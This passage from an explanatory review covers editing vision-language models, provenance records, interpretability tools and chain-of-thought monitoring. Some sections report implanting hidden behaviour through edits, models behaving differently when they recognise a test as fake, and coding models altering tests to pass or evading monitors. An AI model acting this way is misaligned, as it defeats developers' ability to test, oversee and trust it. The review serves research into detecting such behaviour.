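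4. **Negative sample.** It keeps the question but replaces the photograph with a black image, and measures the distance d⁻ to k.
5. **Influence radius.** It combines the two distances into a radius, ε, around the key.

When a user later sends a picture and question, BalancEdit computes their vector at the same point in the network and finds the nearest key. If the vector is within that key's radius, the retrained layer processes the input; otherwise, the original layer does.

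The main text of the paper gives the radius as

ε = (1 − α) · d⁺ + α · d⁻,

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that the developer chooses. With α = 0, the radius would equal d⁺, normally the shorter distance, and the edit would have a narrow reach. The reported results are the other way round. At α = 0, image generality was 95.19% and locality only 16.30%, which indicates a very wide reach. At α = 1 they were 24.22% and 100%. Guo and colleagues describe α = 0 as the case where the negative sample alone sets the radius, and the formula in their appendix agrees:

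ε = α · d⁺ + (1 − α) · d⁻.

The formula in the main text is therefore probably a misprint, one that matters to anyone who implements the method from it. With illustrative distances d⁺ = 2 and d⁻ = 10 and the paper's setting of α = 0.2, the appendix formula gives a radius of 8.4, while the main-text formula gives 3.6.

Neither distance depends on the new answer. If the question about a photograph of a cat were "What is this?", the radius would be the same whether the new answer was the cat's name or its breed. A more specific question may help, but BalancEdit has no direct information about how broadly a fact should apply. The theoretical argument for the method assumes that related inputs always lie closer to the edit than unrelated ones. If that were true, some radius would separate them perfectly for each edit, so the errors below mean either that the assumption often fails or that the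 formula often misses the right radius.

Developers also have to choose α again for each model. Guo and colleagues used only five unrelated examples to choose it. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a separate implementation of BalancEdit in which the chosen values ranged from 0.05 to 0.2 across four models.

### Results on OKEDIT

Guo and colleagues built OKEDIT, a dataset of 5,046 test cases with invented new answers, to show the trade-off. For each case, GPT-4 wrote ten rephrased questions, and an image generator produced ten related pictures. To test locality, GPT-4 suggested a third answer similar to the old and new ones, and the generator made a matching picture. An edit about HP computers therefore must not change the model's answers about something similar, such as a Dell, which is harder than preserving its answers about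 something unrelated, such as a giraffe.

The results below are percentages for MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model from 2023. "Fine-tuning" here means retraining one layer on the new answer.

| Method | Text generality | Image generality | Locality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99.45 | 99.38 | 5.52 | 14.90 |
| IKE | 97.78 | 99.76 | 17.45 | 38.68 |
| MEND | 90.80 | 95.39 | 36.20 | 61.07 |
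| GRACE | 28.31 | 29.46 | 99.99 | 37.84 |
| BalancEdit | 99.87 | 76.46 | 53.14 | 71.58 |

The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For BalancEdit,

3 / (1/99.87 + 1/76.46 + 1/53.14) = 3 / (0.01001 + 0.01308 + 0.01882) = 71.58.

A single low score sharply lowers the harmonic mean. Fine-tuning has an ordinary average of 68.1, not far below BalancEdit's 76.5, but its harmonic mean is 14.90 because it changed nearly every unrelated answer.

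BalancEdit has the best balance in this table, but it still changed almost half of the answers it should have left alone. A developer who can't accept such side effects would prefer GRACE, despite its lower harmonic mean. The 72.21% image generality that Guo and colleagues list for MiniGPT-4 before any edit may be a mistake. It would leave BalancEdit a gain of only 4 points and put GRACE, which changes very little, 43 points below the unedited model. BalancEdit's gain is much clearer on BLIP-2, another 2023 model, where image generality rose from 15.22% to 65.38%, with locality of 61.18%.

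These figures come from testing each edit separately. In a smaller test, Guo and colleagues made 50 edits to MiniGPT-4 one after another. Reliability stayed at 100% and image generality at about 72%, but locality fell from 54.40% with separate edits to 46.25%. Each new key adds a region where an unrelated input can trigger the wrong edit. If each edit had an independent 1% chance of being triggered by an unrelated input (an invented rate), 39% of unrelated inputs would trigger at least one of the 50 edits. Guo and colleagues did not run the other methods through the same sequence, so the test doesn't show which method handles repeated edits best.

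A longer codebook also makes the model slower, because BalancEdit compares each input with the stored keys. Guo and colleagues list slower inference as a limitation, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* that such memory-based methods usually need more resources to run as the number of edits grows. Storage grows too, because each entry includes a retrained layer. But BalancEdit needs no training in advance, and it took about 8 seconds per edit on BLIP-2. MEND took 1.5 seconds per edit after 22 hours of preparation.

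### Tests closer to ordinary use

Standard tests can greatly overstate how reliable an editing method is in actual use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that text-only language models had answered wrongly, edited the models to correct those answers, and asked the questions again under realistic conditions. In Llama-2-7B, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in conventional tests.

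Much of the difference came from *teacher forcing*, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains. In teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens instead of letting the model continue from its own. If the right answer has four tokens and the edited model gets the first one wrong, it may still predict the other three correctly because the tester supplied the right first token. It would then score 75% for an answer that a user would never see.

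Conventional tests also cut the output off at the length of the right answer. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of this cutoff on ROME, a method that rewrites one of the model's weight matrices. In Llama-3-8B, ROME's success rate was 95.4% with the cutoff and 47.8% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen and then kept repeating his name. Other answers began correctly and continued with false statements.

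GRACE did worst, falling from 98.3% to 1.2% in Llama-2-7B. Adding a task instruction before the question moved many inputs outside its narrow radius. BalancEdit also relies on distance to a stored key, though with a wider radius, and its text-generality test only rephrases the question. A deployed product usually puts its own instructions before the user's message, so its developer would need to check that the edit still works with those instructions in place. After 1,000 edits in sequence, the average success rate across the six methods was about 10%.

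Unlike Yang and colleagues, who did not use pictures, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested editing on newer vision-language models in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*. They taught each model to recognise dishes, instruments and other cultural items that it had failed to identify. They avoided invented facts, which can leave the right answer undefined. If an edit relabels one instrument as an oboe, for example, it is unclear what the model should call a real oboe. The table gives some of their results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent.

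| Method | Edited picture | New picture of the same kind of item | Unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last language layer | 100.0 | 70.3 | 84.4 |
| IKE | 96.8 | 96.4 | 29.9 |
| MEND | 93.1 | 85.9 | 80.8 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 6.4 | 99.2 |

IKE and GRACE still fail in opposite ways, so the trade-off is not limited to the 2023 models. Fine-tuning, however, looks much better than it did on OKEDIT. The models, test pictures and training all differ. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.01, while Nikandrou and colleagues tried rates up to 0.0008 and stopped early to prevent overfitting. BalancEdit's large lead over fine-tuning may therefore be partly due to a weak baseline. Neither MEND nor careful fine-tuning solves the problem of repeated edits, though. Nikandrou and colleagues left MEND out of their sequential test because its predictions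 become unreliable once earlier edits have changed the weights. The methods they tested had deteriorated sharply by 50 edits, and fine-tuning the last layer had fallen to near zero on both Qwen3-VL models by 250.

Success on the original input also does not reliably show that an edit has the right reach. Li and colleagues found that, among edits to LLaVA-1.5 that worked on the original input, about 62% had the right reach, 29% failed to carry over to related inputs, 7% affected unrelated ones, and 2% did both. Measured leakage depends on which unrelated inputs are tested. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025), the editing method MEND scored 96% on the usual test of image locality in BLIP-2, but 4% and 7% on two stricter tests.

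Papers continue to report progress with new methods on MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, and *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) claims to resolve the trade-off. Results on these models may not carry over to newer ones. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one existing method did well on BLIP-2 but poorly on Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5.

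### Facts that follow from the edited fact

When one fact is corrected, other answers should usually change too. If an edit replaces Olaf Scholz with Friedrich Merz as Germany's chancellor, the model should also change its answer about which party the chancellor belongs to. Researchers call these consequences *ripple effects*. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that edit weights average less than 50% on RippleEdits, a text-only test of ripple effects. Even that score may overstate how well the methods work, because *PropMEND* (2025) found that 31.9% of the answers in its version of the test appeared word for word in the edit, so a model could get them right by copying.

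BalancEdit is poorly suited to questions that depend on an edited fact indirectly. Guo and colleagues imagine an edit that makes Elon Musk the chief executive of X, followed by the question "Which social app is headed by the leader of SpaceX?" The question mentions neither X nor Musk, so its vector may lie outside the radius within which the edit applies. A larger radius wouldn't necessarily help, because the retrained layer has learned to produce "Elon Musk", but the right answer is "X".

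Nikandrou and colleagues measured a similar failure with pictures. After teaching a model to recognise the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, they could show it the picture and ask where people commonly play "this wind instrument" at weddings. Across all methods and models, accuracy on such questions, and on text-only questions about an item's appearance, ranged from 7% to 28%. In a sample of 448 picture questions for Qwen3-VL-4B, editing corrected 23 wrong answers and made 29 correct ones wrong. In some cases the model may never have learned the background fact. Nikandrou and colleagues also suggest that most methods edit layers too late in the network, after the point where the model normally retrieves facts about what it has recognised.

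An edited model can also give the new answer without having learned the fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models with negated questions, for which the new answer would be wrong, and concluded that most of the apparent success of editing came from shortcuts. In the HP example, a similar question would be which brand the computer is *not*. A model that answers "lenovo" has learned to produce the word without learning what the edit meant. Standard tests would miss this failure, and according to *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), they also don't check whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model.

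### Recording, inspecting and reversing edits

Someone can also use model editing to implant hidden behaviour in a model that otherwise works normally. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that a company downloading such a model may have no way of knowing, because people can share updated models without anyone verifying them.

A *provenance record* is a history of where a model came from and what people have done to it. For each edit, a useful record would include who made it and why, the old and new answers, the test results, and checksums of the model file before and after. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. A company could use this record to confirm that it has the version somebody tested, and to trace a wrong answer to a recent edit. The record can't prove that an edit is harmless, and a dishonest editor may leave something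 out, though a mismatched checksum would still reveal that the file had changed.

BalancEdit makes some of this easier because it stores its edits separately from the original weights. An inspector can count the entries and see which one affected an answer. In an example from Guo and colleagues, an edit changed "baptist church" to "catholic church", and the edited model wrongly applied the new answer to another picture. The nearest key showed that this picture closely resembled the edited one. A developer can then delete that entry or reduce its radius.

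However, the codebook is not a complete record. Its keys and layers are numbers, so a person needs the original request to know what an entry was for. When a new edit directly conflicts with an old one, BalancEdit discards the old entry, and its history is lost unless someone has saved it elsewhere. When edits overlap without conflicting, BalancEdit trains the new layer from the previously edited one, so deleting the first entry may leave some of its effect in the second. The codebook also doesn't record changes made directly to the original weights.

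Without records, edits to the weights are harder to find and undo, but it can sometimes be done. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to recover the new answer from an edited weight matrix alone, without the question. This worked for 91% to 99% of ROME edits in four text-only models. To reverse an edit, they split the matrix into components of different strengths and removed the strongest few, where such edits tend to be concentrated. This restored the original answer in up to 94% of cases in GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, but only 63% in the newer Qwen2.5-7B, which still gave the edited answer about a quarter of the time.

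A developer who has saved the original matrix can restore it exactly, but this also removes any later edits to the same matrix. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) tries to undo chosen edits while keeping the others. A developer with a full record of edit requests could instead return to the original model, repeat only the edits worth keeping, and test the result as a new version.

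## How well can people see why a model gave an answer?

People can use a record of edits to trace an answer to a correction, but most of a model's answers come from its original training and have no such record. To know why a model gave one of these answers, people need an explanation. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it correctly describes what caused the output. Interpretability, defined in the first section as correctly finding out why a model produced an output, requires faithfulness.

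Suppose a model labels a photograph "cardinal" and explains that the bird has a red crest. A birdwatcher would find this convincing because cardinals do have red crests, but the model may have used something else. To find out, a tester can recolour the crest and run the model again. The effect of the crest on the answer is

p("cardinal" | original photograph) − p("cardinal" | photograph with a recoloured crest).

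If recolouring the crest lowers the probability from 90% to 30%, the crest mattered. If the probability stays at 90%, the explanation is probably false, though the model may have used the crest at first and then switched to another sufficient cue, such as the beak. Recolouring may also change the answer simply by making the picture look odd, so the tester should recolour an equally large patch of background for comparison. Even when the test shows that the crest mattered, other causes may have mattered too.

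The same test works on a feature inside the network or a sentence in the model's written reasoning.

### Describing a class by its attributes

CLIP can give a readable account of its choice if somebody describes each class by its features. It normally compares a picture's vector v with the vector t of one sentence per class, using the cosine similarity

cos(v, t) = v · t / (|v| |t|),

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) describes a common extension, in which a language model such as GPT-3 lists features that distinguish each class and CLIP compares the picture with all of them. A simple class score is the average of these similarities.

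In an invented example, a photograph scores 0.31 for "red crest", 0.27 for "black face" and 0.29 for "thick orange beak", which gives "cardinal" an average of 0.29. If the features of a scarlet tanager average 0.25, CLIP labels the photograph "cardinal". This explanation is exact in one respect, because the class score is the average of the listed numbers. Without "red crest", the score for "cardinal" would be 0.28.

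The weak point is the name attached to each number. "Red crest" may score 0.31 because of the crest, or because the whole picture looks like photographs whose captions mention red birds. CLIP's training doesn't separate the two. *Delving into Multimodal Prompting for Fine-grained Visual Classification* (2023) gives the loss for picture i in a batch of captioned pictures as

−log [ exp cos(vᵢ, tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp cos(vᵢ, tⱼ) ],

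which is small when the picture is closer to its own caption than to the others. The loss compares whole pictures with whole captions, so nothing in it requires the words "red crest" to respond to a crest.

In *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), Roth, Kim and colleagues replaced the written features with random words and characters and got similar gains in accuracy. The meaning of the features therefore can't account for all of the improvement they seem to bring, even when they read like good reasons.

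One response is to compare features with parts of the picture. *Interpretable Zero-Shot Learning with Locally-Aligned Vision-Language Model* (2025) argues that whole-picture scores inevitably produce some wrong matches, and it uses *optimal transport* to match regions with features. Each region and each feature has a fixed amount of weight, and the method looks for the assignment P that minimises

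Σ Pᵢⱼ · (1 − similarity of region i and feature j).

A crop of the bird's head would ideally assign most of its weight to "red crest" and little to "black wings". A reader can then see which region supports which feature and test the match by recolouring that region.

The Virginia research introduced in the first section is also about telling apart classes that look alike. It uses prompts to align the distributions of visual and textual features, with the aim of making the classification more transparent. Every attribute explanation depends on this match between words and pictures. A better match makes it more likely that "red crest" refers to the crest, but only an intervention can confirm this for a given picture.

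These methods explain CLIP's own choices. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) explains a different image classifier. It makes an image that emphasises the features behind the classifier's decision, translates that image's features into CLIP's vector space, and picks the closest descriptions from a list that a language model and a vision-language model wrote for that picture and class. This has an advantage over describing the whole photograph because it starts from what the classifier used, but the explanation can only name something on the list.

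Attribute scores can already help a person decide whether to accept a single classification. If the highest-scoring feature is clearly absent from the picture, the reviewer has a good reason to reject the classification. But the scores can't support a decision that depends on the model *not* using something. For example, a hospital might want to know that a classifier ignores the label a scanner prints in the corner of each X-ray, but a list of medical features would look the same whether or not the classifier used that label.

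### Splitting activations into features

Explanations based on a model's internal state don't require anyone to guess the relevant attributes in advance. But single neurons are hard to interpret, since the same neuron may respond to both mobile phones and rulers. A common hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

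A sparse autoencoder, the tool that OpenAI's researchers used to find the "toxic persona" feature, tries to undo this mixing. It turns an activation vector v into a usually longer list of feature strengths a, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

a = ReLU(W₁(v − b)),  v̂ = W₂a + b.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector b to reduce

|v − v̂|² + λ · Σ aₖ.

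The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with a few features. People then name each feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures whether a CLIP feature stands for one thing. It scores each feature by the average similarity between pairs of pictures, weighted by how strongly the feature responds to both. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which is probably a misprint because it would put any rarely active feature near zero.) The best original neuron scored 0.01 at each of the five layers tested. The best feature from one type of autoencoder scored 0.57 to 0.73 when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had neurons,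 and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many.

People mostly agreed with the score. When 71 users compared sets of pictures in 1,000 questions, they chose the higher-scoring set as more focused on one concept 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the scores were close and 93.5% when they were far apart. The comparison of layers is less informative because it reports only the best feature in each layer. A very wide autoencoder has many chances to include a feature that responds to two nearly identical photographs, and such a feature would score close to 1 but explain almost nothing.

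A consistent feature may also have no influence on the output. The same study tested this in LLaVA by changing the strength of one feature in CLIP's vectors for a picture, and LLaVA's answers began to mention or omit the matching concept. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measured influence more systematically and found that only 10% to 15% of neurons and features could steer CLIP's output precisely. The share was no higher for features than for neurons, though the autoencoders supplied thousands more steerable features in total. A feature that fails this test may still affect the output, perhaps together with others, but its name alone is weak evidence of why the model gave an answer.

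CLIP is prone to *typographic attacks*, in which written words in a picture mislead the model about what the picture shows. Joseph and colleagues suppressed selected steerable features in CLIP, which made it more resistant to these attacks than earlier defences had.

### Tracing a computation through the layers

A single feature shows one step of a computation. *Circuit tracing*, which researchers at Anthropic introduced for text models in 2025, tries to connect the steps. It first trains sparse features to imitate the parts of the network that transform each token's vector. It then runs one prompt, holds fixed how much each token draws on the others, and calculates how much each active feature contributes to later ones:

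contribution of feature i to feature j = strength of i × weight of the path from i to j.

A feature with strength 2 and a path of weight 0.4 contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Researchers keep the largest contributions and draw them as a graph from the prompt to the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the graph might run from "webs" through "spider" to "8".

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the substitute features imitate that model imperfectly. To test it, researchers suppress the "spider" feature in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. Each graph covers only one prompt. The method also holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

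In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented a quicker way to find such intermediate steps. Their *Jacobian lens* asks which words an internal state h at layer ℓ would tend to make the model say, now or later. For one prompt, the derivative of the final layer's state with respect to h shows how a small change in h would carry through. Averaging these derivatives over many positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer, J, and

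word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final state into scores for each token. The averaging removes much of what is specific to a single prompt and leaves the general tendency to say a word.

For the question about legs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, these swaps produced the predicted new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

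They also checked whether these directions matter more than the rest of the internal state. They built a separate representation of each unstated step and split it into a part that the lens's directions could express and a remainder. The first part held only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they stopped the remainder from influencing the lens's directions in later layers, the 28% fell to 6%.

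However, much of the model's computation doesn't pass through these directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" internally. The model then said French when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right width even though no number appeared in the lens. The width appeared only when the model had to report it or calculate with it.

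Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division to the one between thoughts people can describe and the automatic control of posture or breathing. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work doesn't settle whether Claude has experiences. For deployment, the more relevant limit is that a model may be using a piece of information even if the readout doesn't show it. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token. The experiments above used text, so they don't show how well the lens reads what a model has taken from a picture.

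Internal methods are currently most useful for investigating a specific suspicion. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations brought out malicious behaviour that the tests had missed. A developer who sees this has good reason to distrust a passing score and delay a release until better tests are available. But no internal method can yet justify releasing a model on the grounds that an inspection found nothing.

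### Reading the model's own reasoning

People can read a model's chain of thought without special tools, but several studies from 2025 found that it often leaves out real causes of the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In the other cases, the chain of thought gave reasons for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

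Hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistent answers to ordinary questions. It asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument for each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, so the problem can be much rarer than the tests with hints suggest.

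Another reply is that a model can follow a hint without working anything out. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) argues that on harder tasks, a model that can't do all the work internally has to write some of it down. A complicated plan to cause harm would then be more likely to appear in the text than a small bias toward one answer. If this is right, chains of thought are more useful for catching serious misbehaviour than for showing a rejected loan applicant whether a small bias affected the decision.

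A model shown a picture can answer from the picture without using its written reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues had two Gemma 3 models write a passage of reasoning, called a *rationale*, for each question in GQA, a set of questions about photographs. They then replaced each rationale with one written for a different picture and question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| What the model received with the question | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
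|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 40.00 | 45.34 |
| Picture and its own rationale | 41.08 | 41.76 |
| Picture and an unrelated rationale | 41.88 | 41.75 |
| Its own rationale only | 40.15 | 37.87 |
| An unrelated rationale only | 7.40 | 16.21 |

The last two rows show that the models could use a rationale when they had nothing else. When they also had the picture, the content of the rationale made almost no difference to accuracy. Asking the larger model to reason first still lowered its score by nearly 4 points, so the presence of the text did have an effect. Yamaguchi and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the input contributed to the answer in a middle layer of the larger model, and found that the picture dominated.

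Equal accuracy doesn't mean that every answer stayed the same, because some could have improved while others got worse. Many GQA questions may also need no reasoning. If so, ignoring the rationale doesn't make the answers to those questions worse, but the rationale is still a false explanation of them.

### Making the answer depend on the rationale

As a remedy, Yamaguchi and colleagues propose *rationale-enhanced decoding*, which changes how the model chooses each token without changing its weights. The model makes one prediction from the picture and question, and another from the rationale and question. The method multiplies them:

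new p(token) ∝ p(token | picture, question) · p(token | rationale, question)^λ.

Both predictions also depend on the answer so far. Developers use separate validation questions to choose λ, which sets how much the rationale counts. This rule is the exact solution to a trade-off between favoring tokens that are likely given the rationale and keeping the new prediction close to the one based on the picture.

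In one of their examples, the question is whether a fence is made of cement or aluminium. The rationale identified aluminium, but ordinary decoding answered "metal". Suppose, with invented probabilities and λ = 1, that the picture gives "metal" 0.6, "aluminium" 0.3 and "cement" 0.1, while the rationale gives them 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05. The products are 0.12, 0.225 and 0.005, so "aluminium" has a probability of about 64% after rescaling to sum to 1. Multiplication favours answers that both sources support, whereas addition lets one confident source determine the answer. On GQA, Gemma-3-12B scored 47.50% with multiplication and 44.67% with addition.

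Yamaguchi and colleagues then repeated the swap on GQA, using rationales that were structured lists of the picture's objects and relations. They also added better rationales written by GPT-4.

| Model and decoding | Own rationale | GPT-4's rationale | Unrelated rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, ordinary | 44.50 | 45.61 | 44.30 |
| Gemma-3-12B, rationale-enhanced | 47.50 | 50.04 | 43.29 |
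| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | 46.69 | 50.85 | 51.76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rationale-enhanced | 61.92 | 63.11 | 41.74 |

With ordinary decoding, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better with an unrelated rationale than with its own. With the remedy, good rationales helped and unrelated ones hurt, as they should if the content matters. Qwen depended on the content much more than Gemma did. An unrelated rationale lowered Qwen's score by 20 points and Gemma's by 4.

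Qwen answered 60.88% of GQA questions correctly without a rationale, and rationale-enhanced decoding improved on this only slightly. The gain was larger on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures. The *Appendix of Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought* reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.3% without reasoning, 55.5% with ordinary reasoning and 61.6% with rationale-enhanced decoding. On the harder MMMU-Pro, the scores were 35.2%, 37.2% and 40.5%. The MMMU and MMMU-Pro tests measured accuracy without swapping the rationales, so the evidence that answers depend on the rationale comes from GQA.

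The method needs access to the model's token probabilities and somewhat more memory. With Gemma-3-12B, it took about two-thirds longer than answering directly but slightly less time than ordinary reasoning.

A developer can reasonably use this method to improve answers and to make a wrong rationale more likely to produce a visibly wrong answer. The rationale is still not a full explanation, because the prediction from the picture also contributes to every token, and nothing in the text describes how the model arrived at that prediction. The rationale may also be false, and the appendix warns that users could trust a mistaken answer more because it follows logically from the reasoning they have read.

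### Measuring what a reader can detect

A chain of thought can be useful for oversight even when it isn't fully faithful. If a coding model writes that it will alter the tests so that its program passes, a reader can catch the cheating even if the text omits why the model chose to cheat. *Monitorability* is how well a reader can predict or detect a property of the model's behaviour. In practice the reader is usually another model, called a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitorability as a new but fragile opportunity for safety.

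Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed three kinds of test in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). *Intervention* tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor detects the change's influence. *Process* tests use problems with few possible solutions, so a correct answer implies that the model took one of a few known routes, and the monitor must identify that route in the text. *Outcome-property* tests use behaviour that the result reveals, such as cheating to pass a coding test that should otherwise be impossible.

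The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of other cases that it correctly clears, through their geometric mean:

√(share caught × share cleared).

A monitor that catches 80% of the cases it should catch and clears 90% of the cases it should clear has a geometric mean of 0.85. A monitor that always raises an alarm has a geometric mean of zero because it never clears a case.

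Intervention tests can't identify which individual answers a hint changed. Suppose a model chooses option B 20% of the time without a hint and 50% with it. The hint accounts for at least 30 of those 50 percentage points, or 60% of the B answers. Guan and colleagues therefore give the monitor full credit for catching the hint's influence if it flags at least 60% of the B answers. This would be too easy if the hint had a tiny effect, so they exclude questions on which the effect is weak. A later rerun of the tests with three small DeepSeek models kept, on average, only 16% to 24% of the questions from two datasets and 3% to 5% from a third. The remaining questions differ between models, which makes the models' scores hard to compare.

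The outcome-property tests come closest to measuring what a deployer wants to know, but their cases are hard to label. One coding task in the rerun set a supposedly impossible limit of 96 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution of 93. If that solution had been labelled as cheating, the monitor would have been wrongly marked down for not flagging it.

Guan and colleagues found most leading models fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors that saw only a model's actions scored much lower overall than those that saw its reasoning. The models it tested pass their activations through the same layers several times before writing each token. On one task, the action-only score for a small model fell from 93% to 32% as the number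 of passes rose from four to eight.

An easier method is to rate only the text of the rationale. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate *legibility* (whether a person can follow the text) and *coverage* (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models scored highly. But a rationale could score highly on both and still have no influence on the answer, as the swaps on GQA show. Emmons and colleagues present the ratings as a way to track a model's normal behaviour, and say developers should combine them with tests against models that try to evade the monitor.

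Monitoring can help people decide which of a model's actions to review. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions involve serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 80% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would catch 8 of the 10 and raise about 100 false alarms, few enough for people to check. Because it would miss the other two, the absence of an alarm is not enough reason to let a model take irreversible actions. OpenAI has said it uses monitors of this kind to flag risky actions while training and testing GPT-6 Astra.

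A good monitoring score doesn't justify presenting the chain of thought as the reason for a decision. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that faithfulness and monitorability each need their own evidence. A bank could use a monitor to catch a model that plans to falsify records. But before giving an applicant the model's written reasons for refusing a loan, the bank would need to check that changing those reasons and the facts they cite changes the model's decisions accordingly.

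## How far can users and developers steer a model's output?

A model is interpretable but not controllable when a person can understand why it gave an answer but still can't get a better one.

Designers of steering methods usually assume that the model can be steered. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test this assumption.

### Reachable and controllable outputs

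Their definitions come from control theory, the mathematics that engineers use to decide, for example, whether a pilot can bring an aircraft to a given height and speed. A conversation begins with a text x₀. At each turn, the user supplies an input u, the model produces an output x, and a measuring function h turns that output into a value y = h(x), such as its length or a formality score from 0 to 1. The *reachable set* contains every value that some series of inputs can produce from that starting text after t turns:

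R(x₀, t) = {y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ lead from x₀ to y}.

A model is *controllable* on a set of values if users can reach all of them from every starting text. Suppose the only starting texts are "Hi" and "Hello". If users can get sentences of 2, 3, 5 or 8 words after "Hi", and of 3, 5, 8 or 9 words after "Hello", the model is controllable on 3, 5 and 8. Cheng and colleagues also use a weaker version, in which a value counts if users can reach it from at least a fraction 1 − α of starting texts.

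*Calibration* is how closely a model's output matches the user's request. If a user asks for five words and gets eight, then asks for eight and gets five, the model can produce both lengths but is badly calibrated.

Nobody can work out these sets from the weights of a large model, so Cheng and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They divide the possible values into N bins, draw m requests at random, and record which bins the outputs fall into. If outputs fall into a certain bin with probability at least p, all m samples miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one such bin is therefore at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, the tester needs

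m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)).

The N is there because m samples can't fall into more than m bins. With 10 bins, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.05, the second term is log(0.005)/log(0.95) = 103.3, so 104 samples will find every such bin with 95% confidence. Measuring more finely with 100 bins raises the number only to 149, but looking for rarer outputs by lowering p to 0.01 with 10 bins raises it to 528.

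To estimate the controllable set, the tester repeats this for k random starting texts and keeps the bins that appear every time. The number of starting texts must satisfy

k ≥ log(ε · δ′) / log(1 − α),

where ε limits how much the estimate wrongly includes and δ′ is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. With α = 0.1 and both ε and δ′ at 0.05, k is 57. But errors in the separate reachable sets add up. If each of the 57 had 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence in the whole result would be only about 5%. Getting it back to 95% would take, for example, 64 starting texts with 198 samples each, or about 12,700 conversations.

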